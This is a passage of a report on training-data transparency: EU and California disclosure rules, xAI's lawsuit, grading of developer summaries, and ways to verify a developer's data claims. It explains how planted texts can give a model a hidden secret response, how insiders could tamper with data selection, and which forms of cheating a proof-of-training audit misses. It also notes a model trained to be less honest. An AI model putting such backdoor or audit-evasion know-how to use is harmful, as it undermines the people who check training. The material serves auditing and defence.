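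None of the three sets of rules expressly gives anyone a right to see a weight or a threshold:

| Detail | EU summary, for the public | EU technical documentation, for authorities | California summary, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection method | General approach, for large public datasets used in part | Required | Whether the developer processed the data |
| Weights | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
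| Filter thresholds | Not required | Not mentioned, but filtering methods are | Not mentioned |
| Reasons | Not required | Required for key design choices | Purpose of the datasets and of any processing |

California requires the summary to cover twelve topics but says it is "not limited to" them, so the state could in principle demand more. The law sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

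### The lawsuit over California's law

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The company published a limited summary the next day, but argued that full compliance would require more. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case went on.

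On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes that xAI had standing to sue because California had declined to rule out enforcement against the company, which made the threat credible. However, xAI failed to show that it would probably win any of its three constitutional claims.

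The claim about compelled speech came closest. xAI argued that California was forcing it to speak, and that the law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California described the summaries as factual disclosures about a product. Bernal decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives customers information for choosing between models. He applied an intermediate test, known as Central Hudson, under which the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. An easier test exists for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertising. (PPC Land describes that test as the stricter one, which is the wrong way round.)

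xAI also suspected a political motive. It quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that California was trying to influence what Grok says by targeting its training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) has long extracts from the ruling, in which Bernal points out that the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Neither the law nor any legislator had used those words.

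Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he said the litigation might still show that high-level summaries are of limited use, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

The experiments on side effects give xAI some support here. Researchers who read the examples in Ye and colleagues' deliberately surprising datasets did little better than guessing when they predicted the side effects, so a short summary is unlikely to let a consumer predict them. But the argument doesn't apply to Bernal's medical example, because the facts a model can supply depend on which documents it was trained on.

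xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and because its open-ended list leaves companies guessing what else they have to publish. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that a list of twelve topics gives fair warning even if it is incomplete. He left some questions for later, such as whether data used in "development" includes more than data used in "training".

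The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. A company making this claim has to identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI wrote mostly about what AI companies in general might lose. It did not say that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual, and it conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret.

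A better argument would probably help xAI most here. A good data mixture is valuable and expensive to find, which is why RegMix and similar methods exist, and a rival could copy one in minutes. But the law does not expressly require developers to disclose their mixture. A list of sources reveals less, although xAI argued in its September reply brief that even a partial list could show rivals what to collect.

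xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta answered in July that facts which help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Several AI researchers and two organizations supported the state. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarizes their argument that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, and that secrecy can hide personal information, illegal material or test questions in the training set.

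The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a difficult question for the state because the law's list is open-ended. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, and none appears to have been issued by early December. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction. The district court has paused its proceedings, the constitutional questions remain open, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

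California's lawyers defend the law by saying that it calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a secret it would have to reveal. If the state wins on that basis, it will find it harder to demand weights or filtering rules later.

### From description to full access

Shen and colleagues, who all work at Stanford University, sort disclosures by what other people actually receive:

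- **Level 1a** is a description of the dataset, such as its sources, size and processing.
- **Level 1b** describes the supply chain, including collection, consent, licenses, vendors and the people who labelled the data.
- **Level 2a** is membership access. Someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data.
- **Level 2b** is access to part of the data, or to the instructions that a developer used to generate it.
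- **Level 2c** is access to all of it.

The EU and California summaries stay almost entirely at level 1. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, because some of the laws' goals require a higher level. The table follows their analysis for the first three purposes. They do not discuss tampering, so the last row is an inference from the experiments on selection, order and poisoning.

| Purpose | Record needed | Basis |
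|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Membership access for authors (2a); license records (1b) | Shen and colleagues |
| Privacy | A statement on personal information (1a, 1b); membership access to look up one person (2a) | Shen and colleagues |
| Bias | A large random sample or all the data (2b, 2c) | Shen and colleagues |
| Detecting tampering | All the data, including what the developer discarded; selection rules, weights and order; a log of who changed each of them and when | Inference |

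If a developer states that the data "may include personal information", a cautious customer can avoid the product, but someone whose divorce records are online can't learn from that statement whether the model trained on them. They could find out through membership access, if the developer answers truthfully and the search also catches altered copies. Defining a match is difficult because a paraphrase or translation may share no exact phrase with the original.

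Even full access to the training data may not be enough to judge whether a model is biased. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can offset an unbalanced dataset by giving more weight to examples from a minority. Representative data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. They add that no current disclosure rule covers weighting inside the training algorithm. This is true of the rules on public summaries, but the EU's technical documentation requirements arguably do cover it, since providers have to explain their key design choices.

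Detecting tampering requires more than level 2c, because attacks through selection or order leave every document unchanged. If an insider has secretly altered a filter, the developer's description will be wrong even if its writer is honest. The EU notice's request for information "in good faith" does not help when the provider doesn't know about the change. The training software would have to write the log automatically, but the log would not need to be public.

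### Enforcement and effects

A second problem is enforcement. Shen and colleagues draw on the history of American food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food is also much easier to check, since a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, while methods for testing statements about training data are still limited.

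On paper, the EU is better prepared than California. It has a standard form, a responsible office and fines of up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. California has no standard form, and its consumers can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. An illustrator whose drawings a company used without permission would have to show that not being told caused a loss, which is much harder than showing that the use itself did. Private plaintiffs also can't collect penalties.

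Full disclosure can even be the riskier choice for a developer. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives authors evidence for a lawsuit that could cost it far more than $2,500. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule. They would probably publish a vague summary rather than none, since a missing one is easy to notice.

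Disclosure may also change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. For disclosure to work, readers have to understand the information, have another product to switch to, and switch in large enough numbers for companies to care. Americans can face some 50 disclosure forms for a federal home loan, but these have not stopped predatory lending. AI users may have no alternative. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, a reader who objects can only stop using them.

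Disclosure rules can also unintentionally encourage companies to over-disclose. After the United States required labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because wrongly listing an allergen is less risky for a company than failing to list one. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material of every kind, but this statement would be useless to everyone else.

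Shoppers read food labels themselves, but the likely readers of a training summary that lists 200,000 domains are journalists, academics and lawyers with software to search it. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind. A standard format and precise figures would be more useful to them than plain language. If the EU's list of domains also included weights, and they knew the sizes of the sites, they could calculate how many times a model was trained on each one.

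## What audits of published disclosures found

Two groups of researchers have graded what AI developers publish about their training data. One group grades the public summaries that EU law requires for individual models. The other compares companies on 100 indicators of transparency, 20 of which concern data. Both groups check whether developers have answered the questions, but can't tell whether most of the answers are true.

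### How researchers grade the EU summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) splits the EU template for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address and whether a link leads to the right page. An evaluator awards 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 otherwise.

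Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, which the researchers set according to how important they think the information is. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now runs the assessment. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the result is a percentage of the maximum possible score:

score = Σ (points × weight) / Σ weight

The sums include only the questions that apply to the model. In a section with two questions weighted 25 and 1, a provider would score 96% for answering only the first and 4% for answering only the second.

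Every summary gets one score for transparency and another for usefulness. Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means people can find, open and understand it. A score of 95% is an A+, 60% is a C+, 40% is a D+, and anything under 25% is an F.

The evaluators assume that a statement is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so a well-written but false summary could get an A+. They also treat optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers that go beyond the minimum, so a provider can lose points without breaking the law. One person marked the first five documents and a second checked the marks. They recorded no disagreements, but this is a weaker test than having two people mark independently, and differences of a few points probably mean little.

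### From four summaries to eighty

The duty to publish began in August 2025 for new models. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprinted what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about their latest models' training data. Each passage was a few sentences at most. OpenAI's listed only public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

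In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers. They also graded a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model because the document's structure resembled the template's.

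The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. In answer to a question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document as its EU summary. They offered to discuss their findings with the other four developers, and only the Apertus team responded. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account.

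In late March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted only four providers with summaries, all for small or open-source models. This changed around 2 August, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. The August figures below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

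| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The increase from 20 to 46 doesn't show that compliance got worse, because developers released more models in those months. The lab also planned to start counting some closely related models separately. In August, for example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need a second summary. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

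Chinese developers have partly caught up. In August, the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December, it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI scored above a C+ on either measure. Only one summary, from the small French company Pleias, got an A+ on both.

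In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for a list of domains. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which of its collections. If they had named the collection, a site owner could look up which of their pages it contains. Some statements left unclear what the provider had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter out illegal content.

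Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission has used its new powers to demand information from AI developers on cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

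### The same form from Apertus and OpenAI

The table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for version 1.5 of Apertus, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | 18, with links and mostly with licenses | Common Crawl |
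| The provider's own crawling | "Yes", without details | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Main domains crawled | None listed | Kinds of site, such as research repositories and legal resources |
| User data | None | Data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | "Yes", without details | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialized models |
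| Removal of illegal content | A named classifier for toxic text, plus quality filters | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

The Swiss institute gives much more detail about public datasets, and OpenAI gives more about crawling and synthetic data. But OpenAI's list of the models that generated its synthetic data doesn't name the specialized internal and third-party models.

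OpenAI's dates for its crawling include 2013, which looks wrong because OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The period may include older pages that others had collected, but the template has a separate field for public datasets such as Common Crawl.

Neither form gives the mixture, but the Swiss institute volunteers two facts about weighting. The amount of text in each language follows how common the language is on the web, which is close to the proportional rule and gives small languages little extra weight. The training loss also excludes about one token in 50, giving those tokens zero weight as prediction targets, which is meant to stop the model from memorizing long passages. The institute reported this exclusion in an optional field.

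The institute also links to code for preparing the data, although some of the code for version 1.5 had not been released yet. An outsider with the code and the datasets could work out much of what the form omits.

The two unexplained "yes" answers initially lowered the summary's grades. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* gave it a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, and criticized the missing details on crawling. By December the grades had risen to B+ and A+, presumably because the institute had corrected the form.

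The grades favor developers with little to disclose. In the summary for the first version of Apertus, four sections did not apply, because the developers had used no private datasets, crawling of their own, user data or synthetic data. Each of the four sections scored 100% for transparency. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* makes it possible to compare only the parts that both developers had to fill in:

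| Part of the assessment | Apertus, transparency | GPT-6 Astra, transparency | Apertus, usefulness | GPT-6 Astra, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 68% | 66% | 93% | 90% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 46% | 100% | 7% |
| Data processing | 100% | 90% | 100% | 57% |
| The document itself | 85% | 85% | 84% | 65% |

The simple average for transparency is 88% for Apertus and 72% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of about 16 points. Over all eight sections, the gap is about 24 points, so about a third of it comes from questions the Apertus team never had to answer. The gap in usefulness doesn't shrink in the same way, and more than half of it comes from the section on public datasets. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a set of notes on an older OpenAI summary with almost the same scores, criticizes the company for naming only Common Crawl and for using language non-experts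 would find hard to understand.

Other leading developers are similarly vague. In the field for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation, and top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". Anthropic answers the template's question about which AI models generated the synthetic data by saying that they were speech-to-text, language and vision-language models.

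Even a fully completed template would miss some important changes between models. Anthropic's summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 got the same score in every section, although Anthropic had removed the business training that made Opus 4.7 less honest. The summaries may differ in wording, but the template has no field for the skills a developer trained a model in.

Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the template's size ranges no longer separate current models. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls into the same top range for text as GPT-5.5.

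### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. Foundation models are large models that companies adapt to many different uses. The index covers everything from computing power to effects on the economy, and 20 of its indicators concern training data:

| Group | Indicators | What a company should disclose |
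|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 12 | How and why it acquired data, the top five sources for each method, payment for licensed data, and instructions to data workers |
| Processing | 3 | What it did to the data, for what purpose and with which techniques |
| Properties | 5 | Size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether others could recreate the data |

These questions cover more than the EU template. A company has to give a breakdown of its data by subject area, which approximates the mixture, and explain why it acquired the data.

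The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret, partly because the 2025 edition added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the newcomers can't explain the falls at companies that the researchers had also assessed in 2024:

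| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

These six companies fell by an average of 15.5 points, but Mistral and Meta account for 71% of the total.

Wan and colleagues also changed many of the indicators, so a company could publish the same information as before and still score lower. Every company submitted a report in 2024, but some did not in 2025, and the researchers collected public information on six companies themselves, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of Mistral's drop may come from not having done so.

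The clearest evidence of a real decline is when a company stops disclosing something it used to disclose. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues report several such cases, but they don't separate how much of the 17-point drop in the average came from these cases and how much came from the new indicators. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much less companies disclosed than before, though the 2025 average is a reasonable measure of how little they disclosed that year. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since Orr cited it in late October 2026.

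A high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a company has published an EU summary for each of its models. IBM and Writer are both among the index's top three companies, but the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's models as missing the summary. The index gives credit for information that a company volunteers in its own report, while the lab looks specifically for the EU summary.

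### The first California statements

California's law requires a high-level summary covering twelve topics. OpenAI's statement, as Orr describes it, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. This list covers the sources in broad terms, along with licensing and synthetic data.

Orr objects that the statement does not explicitly disclose whether the data includes particular copyright holders' works or private information. Copyright and personal information are two of the twelve topics. However, a general sentence that the data includes copyrighted works would probably satisfy the law, and individual authors still wouldn't learn whether their own books were included.

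xAI's statement is a poor guide to what the law can achieve, because the company published it while suing to overturn the law.

OpenAI disclosed more on the EU form, including the name of its crawler, a size range and three of the models that generated synthetic data. A form with separate fields evidently makes it harder to leave out details than a list of topics that a company can cover in a few paragraphs.

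### Whether developers should have to give reasons

Orr argues that even detailed summaries would not make developers accountable, because the summaries describe what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it. Orr adds that developers make many of these decisions ad hoc and revise them as they go, while documentation written afterwards presents them as orderly steps. Readers then can't see that the developer could have decided differently.

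OpenAI writes that it filtered the text for GPT-6 Astra "for quality and safety". The phrase does not define quality, so two developers could both use it even if one favored encyclopedia articles and the other favored friendly chats.

But not everyone needs reasons. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure by their main use. A list of sources helps people assess their rights, the exact mixture helps with theoretical evaluation, the filtering method helps others replicate the data, and the full dataset helps open-source developers. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied a book needs only the list of sources. Most leading developers' summaries don't provide even that, so the more immediate problem is that they reveal too little about what the data contains.

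A developer's reasons for choosing data can't replace the selection rule. Anthropic had a sensible reason for training Opus 4.7 in business skills, but knowing that reason would not have warned anyone about the dishonesty. A developer that secretly favored a friendly newspaper could claim to have chosen it for its quality. An outsider with the rule and the data could at least check whether the rule selects that newspaper's articles. Reasons are most useful for judging whether a rule suits its purpose, and they are more credible if the developer recorded them when it made the decision.

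Competition is one of several possible reasons for developers' secrecy, though it is a better reason to withhold the mixture than the list of crawled websites. Open Future argues that leading developers all use nearly the same public data, so properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets. It suspects that the companies don't want this to be obvious. This is a guess about their motives, and outsiders can't confirm that the lists would match because none of the companies has published a full list of domains.

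The risk of litigation is probably a better explanation for the missing domain names. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, who grade the EU summaries, argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, so companies have an obvious reason not to publish a list that could help the next plaintiff. That is a poor justification for the secrecy, though, since the EU summaries are meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

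Secrecy could also prevent misuse. Because Ai2 had published its pipeline, Graf and colleagues could estimate how often planted comments would reach the training data. An attacker who knew a commercial developer's exact filters could likewise test text against them. This is a reason to show thresholds and blocklists only to regulators or auditors, in confidence, but not to withhold them from everyone.

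Another objection, which the investment firm a16z makes in *AI Model Facts*, is that mandatory disclosure burdens small companies most, because they have few lawyers and could face penalties for mistakes. The EU grades are some evidence against this, since small teams wrote most of the best summaries. But many of those teams used only public data and had already decided to be open, so filling in the form was easier for them than it would be for a small company with licensed data and user chats.

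## Ways to check a developer's account of its data

Suppose a developer says it trained a model on two datasets, weighted 70% and 30%. To verify this, a checker has to establish that the model trained on both, that the weights are right, and that the developer used no other data. Shen and colleagues point out that the last part is difficult. A checker who has the two datasets can look for signs that the model trained on them, but has to guess what an unlisted dataset might contain before testing for it.

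Some of a developer's claims can't be checked by examining the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid its data workers. The methods for checking other claims depend on how much access the checker has.

### From outside the company

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, which is usually lower if the model trained on it. But loss can also be low on text the model never saw, if that text is easy to predict. Stronger versions therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model being tested more closely resembles.

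*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest membership inference tests to models with 10 million to one billion parameters. The test worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gets 0.5. Later researchers cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) for the finding that many weaker tests perform close to chance, especially when developers have removed duplicates from the training data, as most do.

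*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works when someone tests many documents together. Suppose documents from the training data score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than other documents. That gap is almost useless for judging one document, but averaging the scores of 400 independent documents makes the random variation 20 times smaller, so the same gap amounts to four standard deviations of the average. A newspaper could therefore use such a test on its archive, but a person checking for their own divorce records would have too few documents.

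The newspaper would also need comparable articles that were definitely not in the training data. If those articles are all newer, the test may only detect the difference in dates. Puerto and colleagues attribute many earlier successes to shortcuts in the experimental setup.

#### Reading the mixture from a tokenizer

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish theirs, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can reveal the mixture of text used to build it.

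Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in the text, merges it into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published list of merges is therefore a ranking of frequencies. If αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(p) is the frequency of pair p in that category, then the pair m that the procedure merged at a given step must satisfy

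Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

for every other pair p. For example, suppose the text consists only of English and program code, with these invented frequencies per thousand pairs:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| Two spaces | 1 | 40 |
| "i" and "n" | 20 | 10 |

Let a be the share of code. If the first merge is "th", then "th" was at least as frequent as two spaces, so 30(1 − a) + 5a ≥ (1 − a) + 40a, which means a is at most 45%. If the second merge is two spaces, then two spaces were at least as frequent as "in", which means a is at least 39%. Together, the two merges place the share of code between 39% and 45%.

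Hayase and colleagues combined thousands of such inequalities and allowed for small violations, because they had only samples of each category. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points in tests with known mixtures of ten languages, and about 1.3 points for five types of mostly English text, such as books and web pages, whose vocabularies are much more similar.

Researchers used this method to estimate that 63% of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. But a developer can train a tokenizer and its model on different text. For the first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's pretraining data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so they contain no information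 about Meta's data. The method can't detect a small unlisted source, and a developer can prevent its use by keeping the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

#### Planted marks

A dataset's owner can prepare a better test before publishing the data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make any model that trains on the dataset learn a secret response to a secret prompt. The owner makes both from random tokens and keeps them out of the data. The owner then uses a search procedure to generate other texts that would push a model's parameters in almost the same direction as training on the secret pair would, and scatters these texts through the dataset.

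To test a suspected model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's top predictions. The owner chose each token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, so a model that never trained on the dataset has a probability of exactly ℓ/V of ranking a given token in its top ℓ. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and the top 20 predictions, that is about 0.04%. The probability of 5 of 20 secret tokens appearing by chance is about 2 in 10 trillion. These probabilities are the same for any model that never trained on the dataset, so the owner can state the false-alarm rate in advance, which ordinary membership inference doesn't allow.

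The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The probability of a false alarm was about 10⁻⁵⁵, compared with 0.025 for a membership test on 1,000 ordinary training samples. The secret was still detectable after fine-tuning on a billion tokens of clean text.

The planted texts are gibberish, though, and Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that a quality classifier can remove them. Owners also can't protect datasets they have already published. The exact false-alarm rate applies only if the developer uses the tokenizer the owner assumed. A positive result shows only that the model trained on the marked data. *OVIG* (2026) notes that such marks don't establish that a developer followed its declared training process.

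The planted behavior in the experiment never appears in the training data. An investigator who notices strange behavior in a poisoned model may therefore search its data for that behavior and find nothing.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A Croissant file can hold checksums. A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. A digital signature on the hash proves who vouched for it.

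A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but it doesn't prove that the file was sound at that point. Suppose a developer has a gardening manual that recommends cutting 10% of an apple tree's branches, and records its hash on Monday. If an intruder changes the figure to 60% on Tuesday, the hash will no longer match and the developer will notice. But if a contractor had made the same change on Sunday, the developer would have recorded the hash of the altered file, and every later check would succeed.

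In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends hashes to detect changes in stored or transmitted data, digital signatures for authorised revisions, and a signed log of where data came from. It also advises people who publish datasets as lists of web addresses to include a hash of each item. Checking these hashes would reveal that an attacker had bought an expired domain and replaced its content, but not that a page had been altered before the publisher first saved it.

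A training log can extend this protection to the whole run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a design in which the developer first combines the identifiers of all training documents into one hash, called a Merkle root. After each training step or at chosen checkpoints, the log records which documents the model read and a code that commits the developer to the new parameters. Each entry also depends on the hash of the previous one. Someone who changes entry 500 therefore has to rewrite every later entry, and the last hash will no longer match an outsider's copy.

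*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that such checks show only that the records are intact, not that the training ran as recorded. If the identifiers are merely numbers, someone could also replace a document's text and keep its identifier. Hashing the text itself would expose the change.

The training platform, instead of the developer, can write the record. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), engineers submit the model, dataset and settings to a separate system, which runs the training and signs a list of the files and their hashes. This makes it harder for an employee to alter the record afterwards, but the prototype handles only simple tasks on images and tables.

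To detect tampering with selection, a developer would also have to hash the raw data, the filter code and the file of mixture weights.

### Proof of training data

An auditor with all the data could retrain the model and compare the results. This would cost as much as the original training, and slight numerical differences between runs mean that even an honest repeat doesn't end with exactly the same parameters. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper protocol. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at regular intervals, and gives them to the auditor along with the data, code and settings. The auditor then takes these steps:

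1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash every document and combine the hashes into a seed, a number from which a public program generates the starting parameters and the order of the data.
3. Confirm that the first checkpoint matches those starting parameters, and reject the developer's account if it doesn't.
4. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, take about 1% of the documents and test whether the model had just trained on them. Also check for sudden jumps in the parameters or in the loss on held-out text. List any suspicious segments.
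5. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. Retrain the listed segments and check that the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a training history afterwards, because changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting parameters and the order of all the documents. The seed determines the order, so nobody can plant a behavior by rearranging genuine documents. Since the order can include repeated documents, the auditor can also check how many times the model was trained on each source.

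Step 4 relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers recent text better than other text. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memory(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on document d

Suppose that over one segment the held-out loss falls from 3.2 to 3.1, while the loss on a document from that segment falls from 3.2 to 2.9. The document's memory score rises from 0 to 0.2. If the model had not trained on the document, the loss on it would probably have fallen by about 0.1, like the held-out loss, and the score would have stayed near 0.

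The auditor can also estimate the largest share of the claimed data that the developer could have skipped. The auditor first finds the rise in memorization that 10% of held-out documents fall below. About 10% of skipped documents should fall below it too, since the model didn't train on them either. If only 2% of the segment's documents do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment.

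These tests use only about 1.3% as much compute as training. They require four loss calculations on 1% of the data, and each takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text (4 × 1% × 1/3). Retraining the listed segments takes additional compute.

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own protocol, mostly using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

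| Form of cheating | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs to hide the start of the second | Caught: the parameters jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | Caught: the invented checkpoints show no memory of their segments |
| Claiming data that the model never trained on | Flagged by the memory test, then confirmed by retraining |
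| Adding data throughout training | Likely caught when the auditor retrains random segments |
| Adding a large amount of data to one segment | Flagged by an unusual change in the parameters, then confirmed by retraining |
| Adding a modest amount of data to a few segments | Missed |
| Making small direct edits to the parameters | Missed |

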